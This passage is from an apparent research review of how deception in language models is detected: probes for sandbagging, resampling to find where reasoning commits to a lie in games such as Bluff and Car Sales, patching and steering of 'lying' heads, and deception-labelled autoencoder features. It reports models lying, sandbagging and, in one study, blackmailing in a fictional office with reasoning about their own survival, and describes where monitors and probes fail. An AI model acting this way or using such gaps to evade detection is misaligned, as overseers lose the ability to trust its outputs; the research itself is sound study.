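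The follow-up trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B using 287 role-playing responses and tested them on 912 sandbagging responses. All the responses came from existing datasets, so Llama only read them. The researcher scored each sandbagging response in its original form and again after replacing it with the fixed sentence "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the chosen answer. One probe used the average over the whole response, and another, trained separately, used the average over the last four tokens.

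| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher had chosen the four-token window on a different Llama model and settled on the analysis before running this one. Correcting an error in the format of the training responses reduced the difference only to 0.395.

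On the original responses, the probe either usually ranked responses the wrong way round or did slightly better than chance, depending on which tokens were averaged. A reversed ranking by itself is therefore poor evidence that a model represents sandbagging as the opposite of other deception. The experiment also can't show which tokens carry a signal, because each rule for choosing tokens had its own probe, and because the template changed the content of the responses as well as their format. The template replaced the reasoning on which the sandbagging labels were based with a short sentence that may not express any deception.

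The researcher lists several other limits. The study used only one template, which always placed the answer near the end. The confirming model came from the same family as the one used to choose the window, and on Gemma-2-9B the template barely changed the whole-response AUROC. The interval doesn't include variation from retraining the probes. The dataset a question came from was enough by itself to predict the labels with an AUROC of 0.946, and the probes may have used this clue. With the template, both rules scored below 0.5, so neither gave a working detector.

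### Asking a question afterwards

A detector can also add a question after the response and read the activation at the answer. This is last-token pooling with a last token that the researcher has chosen. Hollinsworth and colleagues often ask "Did you respond truthfully?" and write the model's answer for it, once as "Yes." and once as "No.". They then subtract one score from the other:

contrast = score after "Yes." − score after "No."

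After a lie, "Yes." is another lie and "No." is a confession, whereas after an honest response "Yes." is true and "No." is false. Subtracting the "No." score from the "Yes." score removes anything that raises both equally. Suppose sales talk adds 2 to every score from this probe and a false answer adds 1. The contrast is then 3 − 2 = 1 if the sales agent lied about the gearbox and 2 − 3 = −1 if it was honest. Without the subtraction, "Yes." would score at least 2 in both cases, and the detector might flag every sales conversation.

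The wording of the question can matter a lot for small models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested for actions an agent had taken towards a hidden task, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, it changed the AUROC by at most 0.06.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a probe on activations recorded at a model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it had lied. They told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Honest models and lying models that deny it both answer "No", so the probe can't rely on that word alone. The paper compares this probe with one that was trained using honest and deceptive instructions and averages over the response. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share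 of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Type of lie | Averaging probe, balanced accuracy | Averaging probe, AUROC | Question probe, balanced accuracy | Question probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Trained | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The trained lies came from models fine-tuned to deny something, such as a belief about the user's gender. On these, the question probe had higher balanced accuracy but the same AUROC, so it ranked responses no better overall. Its advantage was that its cut-off still worked. Cooney and colleagues had set both probes' cut-offs to flag 1% of ordinary responses. The probes also had different training data, so the difference may not be due to pooling.

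Results elsewhere are mixed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that adding a prompt about the task considerably improved probes for moderation, question answering and sentiment. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added "Did you respond truthfully?" and a "Yes" before applying its lie detectors. This helped a lot on one dataset with Llama, slightly on another and not at all on a third, but with Qwen it lowered the AUROC on every dataset.

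Even when the question helps, the model may be making a new judgment about the reply, as with the request that Ichmoukhamedov and Martens added to their conversations. The improvement therefore isn't evidence about where the response marked the lie.

### A measure that needs many tokens

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, proposes a measure of deception that requires no training or labels. It takes the activations at one layer for all tokens and stacks them in a matrix with one row per token. The matrix's singular values, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, measure how much of it lies along each of its main directions. The measure is the share that remains after the eight largest:

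residual rank = 1 − (σ_1 + … + σ_8) / (σ_1 + σ_2 + …)

Nyoma averages this over layers. A high value means the activations spread over many directions, which Nyoma takes as a sign that the model's knowledge conflicts with its output.

A matrix with eight rows has at most eight singular values above zero, so the residual rank of any text of up to eight tokens is 0. The measure therefore needs a longer text and could not detect a lie at a single token, even if models marked every lie at one word. Residual rank also grows with length. If every token had its own direction and all were equally strong, it would be 0.2 for 10 tokens and 0.6 for 20. The matrix also includes the prompt, so the instructions and the answer can both affect the result.

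Nyoma's first test used two versions of GPT-2, a small, old language model. One copy was trained to answer questions correctly unless the word "TRIGGER" appeared, and then to answer wrongly. Another copy was trained only on the wrong answers, so supposedly it had learned no correct answers for them to contradict. On the smaller version, the residual rank was 0.165 for the triggered answers and 0.077 for the same wrong answers from the second copy. Being wrong can't explain this gap, but the trigger might, because it appeared only in the first copy's prompts. When a question is barely longer than eight tokens, adding even one or two can raise the residual rank considerably.

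The later tests used ordinary chat models with up to 7 billion parameters. Nyoma told them to lie as part of a role-play and compared each lie with the honest answer to the same question. The lie had the higher residual rank for all 18 facts on one model, all 40 on another and all 34 on a third. In a bluffing game where the models invented their own lies, the lie ranked higher for all 24 facts on one model and all 11 on another. The samples are small, but results this consistent are unlikely to be chance. However, the lying and honest runs always had different instructions, and the wording of those instructions could account for the entire difference in rank.

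Nyoma checked for the effect of length by padding the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens. On the smallest chat model, this raised the average for honest answers from 0.160 to 0.179, against 0.238 for lies, and each of the 20 lies still scored higher than its honest counterpart, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. Padding with varied text would be a harder test, because repeated tokens probably have similar activations and add few new directions, whereas a role-play instruction contains many different words.

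On the same model, Nyoma also trained a linear probe on the last token alone. Trained on role-play lies about geography, the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, so a single activation was enough to distinguish them. Nyoma cautions that this probe may have learned to recognise the wording of the role-play instruction, which could equally be what residual rank detects.

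## When a model commits itself to deceiving

Pooling rules work on finished responses, so they can't show when a deceptive outcome became likely. In a model that reasons in text before it answers, deception could become likely well before the lie appears. The sales agent might write forty sentences of private reasoning before it tells the buyer anything about the gearbox, and one of those sentences might determine what it says.

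### Resampling from a partly written text

Researchers can look for such a sentence without reading any activations. They keep a model's text up to the end of some sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and count how many of the finished responses deceive. If M is the number of continuations from the end of sentence k, then

p̂(k) = (number of the M continuations that end in deception) / M

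This estimates p_t, the chance of a deceptive outcome, at the end of sentence k. The change that comes with the sentence is

Δ_k = p̂(k) − p̂(k − 1)

Suppose 15 of 50 continuations deceive the buyer when the text stops just before "I'll keep quiet about the gearbox", and 40 of 50 do when it stops just after. Then Δ_k is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the model almost always wrote that sentence next, p̂(k − 1) would already be near 0.8 and Δ_k near 0. A large Δ_k therefore means that the model could easily have written something else at that point.

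Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed the general method on mathematics problems in *Thought Anchors*. They let a model finish its reasoning 100 times from each point, and found that the sentences that changed the answer most were those that made plans or expressed doubt. They left out runs in which the model replaced the original sentence with one that meant much the same, since those runs show little about what would happen without that sentence. Earlier researchers had instead interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer at once. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations seemed to matter most. Forcing an answer underrates early steps, because a good plan may reliably lead to the right answer even though the model can't give that answer until it has done the calculation.

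### Five games in which deception pays

*The Point of No Return* applies resampling to deception. It introduces five games in which one player knows something the other doesn't, and a program can label each move by checking it against fixed rules.

| Game | What the model knows | What counts as deceptive | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Its own cards | Playing a card that doesn't match the rank it has to claim | Yes, though the game invites it |
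| Maze Guide | The shortest routes to the exit | Recommending a step that is on none of them | Not necessarily |
| Investment Advisor | Returns, risks and its own commissions | Recommending the product with the highest commission, lowest return and highest risk | Not necessarily |
| Car Sales | A list of the car's defects | Choosing to conceal a defect the buyer asks about | Sometimes, but it may be an omission or an evasion |
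| Offer Negotiation | Its position in a salary negotiation | Claiming to have a higher offer from elsewhere | Yes, if the model takes itself to have no such offer |

In the Bluff prompt printed in the paper, the model holds two 4s, a 7, a 9 and an 11 and must claim that any cards it plays are 5s, so its only honest move is to play no cards.

No prompt orders the model to deceive, but some come close. The maze guide's stated goal is to keep the explorer in the maze longer, and the car seller picks between two actions named "disclose" and "conceal". The games therefore show how models settle on deception when it is an obvious option, but not whether they would think of it themselves.

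The researchers tested three models that DeepSeek had trained to reason (R1-Distill Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They sampled several responses from each game position and kept the position only if at least one was honest and at least one was deceptive. For every model and game they collected 2,500 responses of each kind, for a total of 100,000. This excludes positions from which a model always deceives, where the prompt alone determines the outcome.

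They drew 50 continuations from each prefix they tested. To save computation, they tested only 14 or 15 prefixes per response on average, using a binary search for the point where p̂ first exceeds 0.5 and then looking more closely where p̂ rose most. This search can miss an early rise that the model later reverses. Even with this shortcut, the project used 24 graphics processors for about six weeks, and resampling at every token would take far more computation.

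The paper calls a sentence a deceptive commitment juncture if Δ_k is above 0.3, and an honest one if Δ_k is below −0.3. With 50 continuations, the standard error of p̂ is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07, and the standard error of the difference between two estimates is about 0.10. Sampling noise alone will therefore rarely produce a jump of 0.3, but it could push a true rise of 0.2 over the threshold up to one time in six. Since most changes above 0.1 are between 0.1 and 0.2, some of the reported junctures are probably smaller rises inflated by this noise. In a check on 100 short Bluff responses, estimates from 50 continuations placed 94.4% of large jumps within one sentence of where 100 continuations placed them.

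### How often the chance of deception jumps

| Model | Deceptive responses with a jump towards deception | Average position of the first one in the reasoning | Honest responses with a jump towards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

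The reasoning always comes before the move, so any jump in it must precede the deceptive act. In the experiment, these positions put the first jump roughly 15 to 30 sentences before the end of reasoning of average length.

In one Bluff response, the model is comparing tactics and writes, "So waiting longer before revealing may be beneficial." The estimated chance of deception jumps at the next sentence, which begins, "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is", and settles on a deceptive play. The last token of that sentence also attends more to the sentence just before it than the last token of the previous sentence did to the one before that.

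People can often see these turning points too. The researchers showed crowdworkers excerpts that stopped just before or just after the committing sentence and asked what the model would do. By majority vote, the workers predicted deception in 26.1% of the shorter excerpts and 78.7% of the longer ones. For the rest, they mostly couldn't tell. Other workers were asked to find the sentence that made the decision clear. About a third of their responses named none, but when a majority chose a sentence, 96.8% of the time it was the one resampling had identified.

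Many deceptive responses contain no jump. One possible reason is that the chance of deception is already high at the start. Because that chance ends at 1 in a deceptive response, the changes along the way must add up to 1 − p̂(0), where p̂(0) is the estimated chance at the start. If it starts at 0.8, only 0.2 is left to gain, and no rise can exceed 0.3 unless the chance first falls. GPT-OSS-20B may often start with a high chance of deception. As the investment adviser, it made a large jump towards deception in only 2.2% of its deceptive responses, but a large jump towards honesty in 78.6% of its honest ones. We would expect this pattern if the model were likely to deceive from the start and occasionally shifted to honesty during a response.

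The chance of deception could also climb in small steps. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern with multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint. They took reasoning that had followed the hint without mentioning it, removed the hint from the prompt, and resampled after each sentence. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. The models weren't necessarily deceiving anyone, but a model could drift into a lie in the same way. Finally, the chance of deception might stay near the middle until the move itself settles the outcome.

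The labels make all of these figures harder to interpret. *The Point of No Return* acknowledges that its maze game treats every move off the shortest path as deceptive, even if the guide merely made a mistake. The highest rate of jumps for any model and game, 81.8%, comes from Qwen-7B in the maze, so some of the responses counted there may be mistakes rather than lies. In Bluff, which has the clearest false claims, between 26.1% and 44.4% of deceptive responses contained a jump, depending on the model. In the negotiation game, the rate was 57.9% for Qwen-7B but between 2.0% and 7.1% for the other three models. Models therefore do sometimes commit abruptly to a lie, but this isn't the usual pattern for every model or every kind of lie.

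### What a jump implies about the model's state

Resampling rules out the simplest version of the idea that the model has already decided to deceive and the committing sentence only reveals that decision. Every continuation from a prefix starts from the same text and so from the same activations. If 40% of the continuations deceive, the activations at the end of the prefix can't contain a decision that distinguishes them from the other 60%, because the outcome depends on which words are sampled next. At best, a probe there could recover the 40% rate.

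*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that a model commits itself by writing something down and then staying consistent with it. In a guessing game, two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". All runs were identical up to that point, so no run could contain its own secret choice, and the models' later answers were spread over the ten options. When Shkolnikov instead let a model draw an option and left it in the text, the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of cases.

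A jump also doesn't show that the model favoured deception. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, models answered questions about a log they had just read. The sampling settings usually made the false answer impossible, but where they allowed it, about one in five sampled answers was false. False answers were sampled even when the model gave the true answer a higher probability. An unlikely draw could start a deceptive plan in the same way, and the model might then follow it. One could check this by measuring how probable the committing sentence was given the text before it.

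A small Δ_k doesn't prove that a sentence is unimportant either. Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning of four models that had blackmailed somebody in a fictional office, and found that an idea they removed often came back a few sentences later. When they kept resampling until it stayed away, removing sentences that planned the blackmail clearly changed the outcome, whereas removing sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect. The stated motive seems to have been closer to a justification than a cause. If the sales agent's plan to hide the fault is equally persistent, deleting the sentence that first states it may change little, because the model will generate the plan again.

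### Recognising commitment in a new game

If jumps have something in common inside the model, a classifier trained on some games should detect them in others. *The Point of No Return* trained classifiers on four games and tested them on the fifth, rotating through all five. Each classifier uses the reasoning up to and including a sentence to classify that sentence as a jump towards deception or not, so it detects a commitment that has just happened rather than predicting one.

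| What the classifier reads | AUROC on an unseen game, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Words of the latest sentence | 0.482–0.544 |
| Words of the whole reasoning so far | 0.470–0.530 |
| Final-layer activation at the last token | 0.645–0.714 |
| Attention from the last token | 0.641–0.729 |
| Attention and a compressed form of the activation | 0.701–0.755 |

Words are nearly useless across games because each game has its own vocabulary. Commitments in the investment game mention commissions and risk, while those in Car Sales mention concealing and revealing. The attention measures record how strongly the last token attends to the current sentence compared with earlier text, how concentrated its attention is, and how both have changed since earlier sentences. Changes in where the model attends transferred better than the concentration of its attention.

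Single activations therefore carry some information about commitment that isn't tied to one game's wording. An AUROC of about 0.7 is still far too low for a usable alarm, since a response has dozens of sentences and at most a few jumps. It is also unclear whether the classifiers detect deception. Jumps towards honesty had their own classifiers, and those using attention measures did about as well, with AUROCs of 0.660 to 0.711. Both sets of classifiers might be detecting the moment when a model stops weighing options and chooses one. Researchers could test this by checking whether the classifier for deceptive jumps gives low scores to honest ones.

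### Changing the committing sentence

The same paper used patching to test whether particular attention heads help produce the committing sentence. For each jump, the researchers paired the deceptive sentence with an honest continuation the model had written from the same prefix. They ran the model on the deceptive sentence while replacing the outputs of selected heads, token by token, with those recorded on the honest text. They then measured how far the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens fell.

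The researchers chose the heads using Bluff alone. They ranked every head by a gradient-based estimate of the effect of replacing its output, then kept the smallest group they tried that at least halved the probability on a validation set. They used the same heads in the other games, and the table gives the average reductions there.

| Model | Heads replaced | Honest activations | Same number of random heads in the same layers | Activations from unrelated deceptive sentences | Adding a deceptive direction |
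|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% | 12.8% | 18.7% | 10.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% | 10.4% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% | 4.7% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% | 31.4% | 69.1% | 50.6% |

(The Qwen-7B figures cover three of the other games, and the rest cover all four.)

The random heads show that the choice of heads matters. The last two columns test whether honesty matters too. If it does, activations from other deceptive sentences, or the deceptive direction, shouldn't make a deceptive sentence much less likely. For the two Qwen models, honest activations had more than twice the effect of deceptive ones. For GPT-OSS-20B the two effects were close, and even the deceptive direction halved the probability, so most of the effect in that model could come from disturbing heads it needs to write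 any particular sentence.

Another problem in all four models is that the measure is the probability of one exact sentence, which activations from any different sentence could lower. The honest activations come from the same prefix, but the unrelated deceptive ones come from other situations. A closer control would use a second deceptive sentence that the model wrote from the same prefix. If its activations lowered the probability just as much, the heads would carry the content of the next sentence rather than a commitment to deceive.

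Steering gives more direct evidence because it measures what the model does next. The researchers averaged the difference between honest and deceptive activations at the selected heads in Bluff, then added it to Qwen-7B for the first 50 tokens after prefixes that usually led to deception. The deception rate fell in every game, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. The test covered only one model and ten prefixes per game. The paper notes that the model could recommit to deceiving once the steering stopped, so stronger or longer steering might have reduced deception further.

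### Decisions before the first word

Commitment may also come before any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether reasoning models would call an external tool. A linear probe often predicted the choice before the model had written any reasoning, and steering along the decision direction reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning then often justified the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also decoded answers in advance, but steering had little success in changing them in the one reasoning model it tested. The paper suggests that its probes detect concepts such as plausibility, which determine the answer in context, rather than a stored answer.

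*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite order in a model that decides whether to intervene. When the model reasoned first, a probe predicted its decision only slightly better than was possible from the input text alone, until near the end of the reasoning, when the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976. With reasoning switched off, the probe's AUROC was 0.997 before the model wrote anything.

None of these studies is about deception, but they help explain when a probe can detect a decision early. A probe that reads the prompt can predict the outcome only as far as the prompt determines it. If some prompts nearly always lead to a tool call and others almost never do, an early probe will predict the calls very well. *The Point of No Return* kept only positions that led to both outcomes, so it studied cases in which the outcome was still quite uncertain.

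By contrast, when a model is instructed to lie, the prompt determines that it will deceive. The experiments in *Can LLMs Lie?* use such instructions, so they can't find a moment of decision, but they show how Llama-3.1-8B prepares its false answer at the chat template's filler tokens, before the answer starts.

The researchers told the model to lie about the capital of Australia and used the logit lens to read its predicted words at each layer. At the question mark, the late layers predicted "Canberra" with high confidence. At one of the filler tokens, their predictions were split between wrong answers, including Sydney and Perth. By the last filler token, they predicted "Melbourne". The true answer was thus readable just before the lie, which supports the idea that this kind of lie conflicts with something the model represents.

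The model also predicted its answer early when answering honestly, so early prediction isn't specific to lying. The interventions that often restored the true answer are better evidence of a process that is. Over 200 examples, switching off the feed-forward parts of any five neighbouring layers within roughly the first 15, at the filler tokens, made the model much worse at lying but had little effect when it was told to answer truthfully. Blocking the filler tokens' attention to the question's subject, or to words such as "lie", also disrupted lying. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

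The paper concludes that the filler tokens serve as a scratchpad specifically for lying, but the results don't show that their role is specific to lying. When the model answers honestly, "Canberra" is already available at the question mark, so little computation remains. When told to lie, the model has to find a different city. It would also have to do this if asked to name Australia's largest city instead of its capital, which involves no lie. If switching off the same layers also disrupted that task, it would suggest that the model uses the filler tokens to follow instructions that change the obvious answer, whether or not they involve lying.

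In the same paper, switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced false answers to about the model's error rate when it isn't lying. These heads were picked one after another for their effect on instructed lying, so they too might carry out the instruction rather than anything common to all lies. Steering the model by adding a direction for honesty also raised the share of honest answers under an instruction to lie, from 20% to 60%.

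Even if a model prepares to lie before it answers, there may still be a signal at the false words. The researchers also scored each token of two longer responses about artificial intelligence, one honest and one dishonest, along a direction that separates instructed lies from truths. Scores were higher in the dishonest response, especially at the tokens that stated the lie. A trace of the instruction could raise the scores throughout, but it wouldn't by itself explain why they were highest at those tokens. But this is one example, and the paper didn't measure how well such scores identify false words in other responses.

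## Whether the model uses the signals that probes find

Probe scores alone can't show whether a model uses what the probe detects. To test this, researchers remove or add the direction the probe found, or patch activations from one run into another, and see whether the model's answers change. Side effects can make the results hard to interpret. Removing a direction may damage other abilities, in which case the model may stop lying only because it can no longer follow the conversation. Researchers can check for this by removing random directions for comparison and by testing the model on unrelated tasks. Adding a direction at high strength can push activations to values the model never produces by itself. Patching copies everything in an activation, including information the researcher wasn't looking for.

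### Patching a lying model

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023), an early attempt to find where in a model lying happens, shows the problem with patching. Campbell, Ren and Guo asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true, under system prompts that told it either to be honest or to lie. They wrote the start of its answer ("The statement is definitely") so that the next token would be its verdict. Its answers were over 95% correct with the best honest prompts and often less than 5% correct with the best lying prompts.

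The researchers then copied the outputs of attention heads from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 tokens. Replacing every head in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To find which heads mattered, they left out one at a time on 50 scientific statements. Only 46 heads, or 0.9% of those in the network, lowered accuracy when left out. Patching just these 46 worked better than patching all the heads in the five layers, possibly because some of the others make honest answers less likely. The table gives accuracy on four of the six topics.

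| Run | Scientific facts | Cities | Companies | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest | 96.2% | 83.9% | 98.4% | 89.9% |
| Told to lie, 46 heads from the honest run | 83.0% | 68.8% | 72.1% | 63.5% |
| Told to be honest, 46 heads from the lying run | 19.5% | 48.2% | 9.3% | 13.1% |
| Told to lie | 4.4% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

The effect carried over well to new topics, given how few statements the researchers used to choose the heads. It was weaker on inventions and chemical elements, where the patched lying model's accuracy stayed below 50%.

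It is less clear what the heads carry. The honest run was about the same statement, so its activations may already contain the right verdict, and patching may have just copied that verdict into the lying run. One test would be to patch in activations from an honest run about a statement with the opposite truth value. The heads would carry something like honesty if the model then judged the statement in the lying run correctly, but they would carry the answer if it gave the verdict from the honest run.

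Campbell and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a statement was true in the honest runs and tested them on the lying ones. Long and colleagues' study of true-or-false verdicts did not include this transfer test. In the early and middle layers, some probes stayed about 90% accurate. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell as low as 10%, meaning they labelled most true statements false and most false statements true. The model therefore seems to compute whether a statement is true first and reverse the result around layers 19 to 23, where the 46 heads are. But any instruction to give the opposite answer would require such a reversal, whether or not the model was lying.

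The 2024 workshop paper *Interpretability of LLM Deception* looked for a common pattern in 20 chat models from four families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It describes three successive stages in how activations change from layer to layer when a model knowingly lies. Whether a model reached the third stage predicted whether it was capable of lying. The few layers and heads that mattered in patching all belonged to the third stage, and steering reduced lying effectively only at that stage. These findings make it unlikely that the 2023 result was peculiar to one model. They show at which depth an intervention works, but not whether the model marks particular words as lies.

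### Answering as a scholar of 1500

A truth probe's score can change together with a model's answer even if the model doesn't use what the probe measures. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this on Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. When asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, the models called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% normally. The truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true than before.

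Ghosh then removed the truth directions and measured how much of the persona's effect disappeared:

share removed = (effect before removal − effect after removal) / effect before removal

For example, suppose the persona raises the acceptance of old falsehoods from 5% to 65%, but only to 60% after the direction is removed. The effect has fallen from 60 to 55 percentage points, so removing the direction eliminated about 8% of it. In the actual experiment, the share was between 0% and 13%. The scores of a truth probe trained at the position where the model answers correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh reports similar results when models wrote full sentences and in tests with LoRA, and concludes that most of the change in answers comes from something else that the persona changes at the answer position.

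A direction can correlate strongly with an answer without affecting it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the persona adds the same amount to both, and later layers use only the second. A probe that reads the first number will predict the answers perfectly, but removing that number won't change them.

Redundancy could produce the same result. Suppose instead that the model outputs "true" whenever either number is above 1, and the persona raises both to 2. Removing either number alone has no effect, although together they fully determine the output. If the model added up ten equal copies of a truth signal, removing one would weaken the push towards "true" by a tenth, which is in line with Ghosh's figures. Redundancy is a realistic possibility because Boxo and colleagues found many directions that can be used to tell right arguments from wrong ones. Linear removal can also miss information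 stored non-linearly, and Ghosh stresses that the results cover only linear probes.

Adding the truth direction without the persona would help distinguish these explanations. If this made an ordinary assistant accept the old falsehoods, the direction would be at least one cause. If it had no effect at strengths that left the model coherent, the direction would look more like a by-product.

The persona might also change which direction represents truth. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and that these differences affect how well probes and steering work. A truth direction taken from an ordinary assistant might therefore be the wrong one to remove when the model plays a scholar of 1500. But truth may be more stable than such traits. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe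 What They Say?* found that truth probes retrained for characters with outdated beliefs stayed close in direction to the original. Redundancy therefore seems the more serious reason to doubt Ghosh's conclusion.

On the traditional definition, the scholar's answers aren't lies, just as an actor's lines aren't. They do look like knowing falsehoods if we judge the model's beliefs by its answers without the persona, since the same models then reject nearly all the statements. But that test assumes that the persona doesn't change the model's beliefs.

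*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers some evidence that role-playing changes a model's internal truth signals at least slightly. The study compared falsehoods that people of the character's era believed with other falsehoods on the same topics. Truth probes scored the believed ones as less false, for every method of creating the persona and nearly every character. Giving the model unrelated facts, or shuffled biographical facts, did not reproduce the gap. A probe trained to tell the two kinds of falsehood apart pointed in a direction almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the truth probe wasn't simply recognising what the character would say.

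These results suggest that role-play changes more than the words a model writes. But if Ghosh is right that the answers hardly depend on the truth direction, a shift along that direction is weak evidence of a change in belief, at least if beliefs are supposed to help predict what a model does. The scholar's answers are better described as role-play than as lies, but they show that a truth probe's readings can match a model's answers even when those answers are false. A detector that relied on such a probe to spot statements the model believes false could miss falsehoods written in character. The removal test would be more direct evidence about lying if the model were under pressure to mislead somebody.

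### Features labelled "deception"

Some sparse autoencoder features already have labels such as "deception and manipulation". *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) monitored these features while a model lied, and also turned them down to try to stop it lying.

The researchers adapted a party game in which players have secret identities. Each model read an invented transcript of six rounds, in which it was the hidden leader of the Fascist team and the other players demanded to know its side. The rules forbade lying, but the incoming president could pardon a liar, so claiming to be a Liberal was the easiest way to win. All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the results show that the models can lie in the game, but not how often they do. Models also lied in a version that replaced the political language with snails and slugs.

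GemmaScope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Its features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers steered more than 100 features related to deception. Even when they turned these down as far as the tool allowed, the model still claimed to be a snail although it was the slugs' leader. Turning down the feature for bananas with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

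The labels probably explain part of this, because they describe the texts on which a feature is strong. A feature that responds to news reports about fraud will get a label such as "deception", but it may not respond when a model says "I am a Snail", because that sentence doesn't mention deception and is a lie only in context. The secrecy feature fits this explanation, because the whole game is about hidden identities. The study's main analysis doesn't compare this feature's activity at the word "Snail" with its activity elsewhere, or with its activity in games where the model really is a snail, so it can't show whether the feature tracks the lie.

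The steering result is also weaker evidence than it may appear. If the features were already inactive during the lies, turning them down would have had little effect, and turning a deception feature up wouldn't be expected to make a model honest. If several features contribute to a lie, changing one at a time might not stop it. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The results show that a label is a poor guide to what a feature does, but they don't show that the autoencoders contain no feature for lying.

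The same paper reports more success with unlabelled features. On 149 prompts about insider trading, they separated cases where the model made the illegal trade from cases where it refused. However, the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades and quantity fields in structured data. One would expect this if the features reflected the subject and format of a trade. Making an illegal trade is also not in itself a lie.

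*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports much better results with steering, though on a different task. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, so researchers can trace how features in one layer influence those in the next. Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a secret word in prompts such as "The word is xhf2l1jk, and it needs to stay hidden", then had the user ask for it. They counted every response that didn't reveal the word as deceptive, so a polite refusal would count even though it needn't mislead anybody.

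To find deception features, they started at words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt, followed the connections from there to the output, and noted features related to concealment. They kept a feature if steering it changed the outcome, and found 112. They then steered the ten that occurred most often. If x is a feature's normal activation, their settings replaced it with

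x + 5x = 6x (positive steering) or x − 5x = −4x (negative steering)

Negative steering made the model reveal the secret in every case where it had previously withheld it, and never had the opposite effect. Positive steering made it withhold the secret in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, but also made it reveal the secret in 50% of the cases where it had previously withheld it. If the features simply promoted deception, strengthening them shouldn't make the model reveal the secret. At six times their usual strength, they may have disrupted the model's handling of the prompt more generally. Negative steering has a similar problem, because it pushes a feature far below zero rather than just switching it off.

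Two of the ten features, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", had the most connections to the others. The researchers compared this pair with all 28 possible pairs of the remaining eight.

| What was steered | Change measured | Success | Average of control pairs | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two central features, negatively | From withholding to revealing | 100.0% | 45.8% | Below 0.001 |
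| The two central features, positively | From revealing to withholding | 17.3% | 3.7% | Below 0.001 |

The differences are large, but the p-values look too small. With 28 control pairs, a test that ranks the target among its controls can't give a p-value below 1/29, or about 0.03. With the 100 random groups that Lim and colleagues used for the top ten features, the minimum is about 0.01. Smaller values would require an assumption about how the control results are distributed, and the paper states none.

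The comparison for the top ten has another flaw. Steering multiplies a feature's existing activation, so it has no effect on a feature that is inactive on a given prompt. The ten most common features were each present in 55% to 95% of prompts, whereas a random group from the other 102 would usually have fewer active features to steer. The top ten could therefore have had a larger effect just because they were active more often. All the controls also came from the list of deception features, so the experiment didn't test how much unrelated features would have changed the model's behaviour.

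Since the search began at the words of the instruction, the simplest explanation is that the features carry the information that the secret should stay hidden, and that without it the model doesn't withhold the word. This is a causal role, and it may be why steering worked here but failed in the party game, where the model had no instruction about what to hide. But it doesn't show that any feature marks a false statement, because the task doesn't require the model to say anything false.

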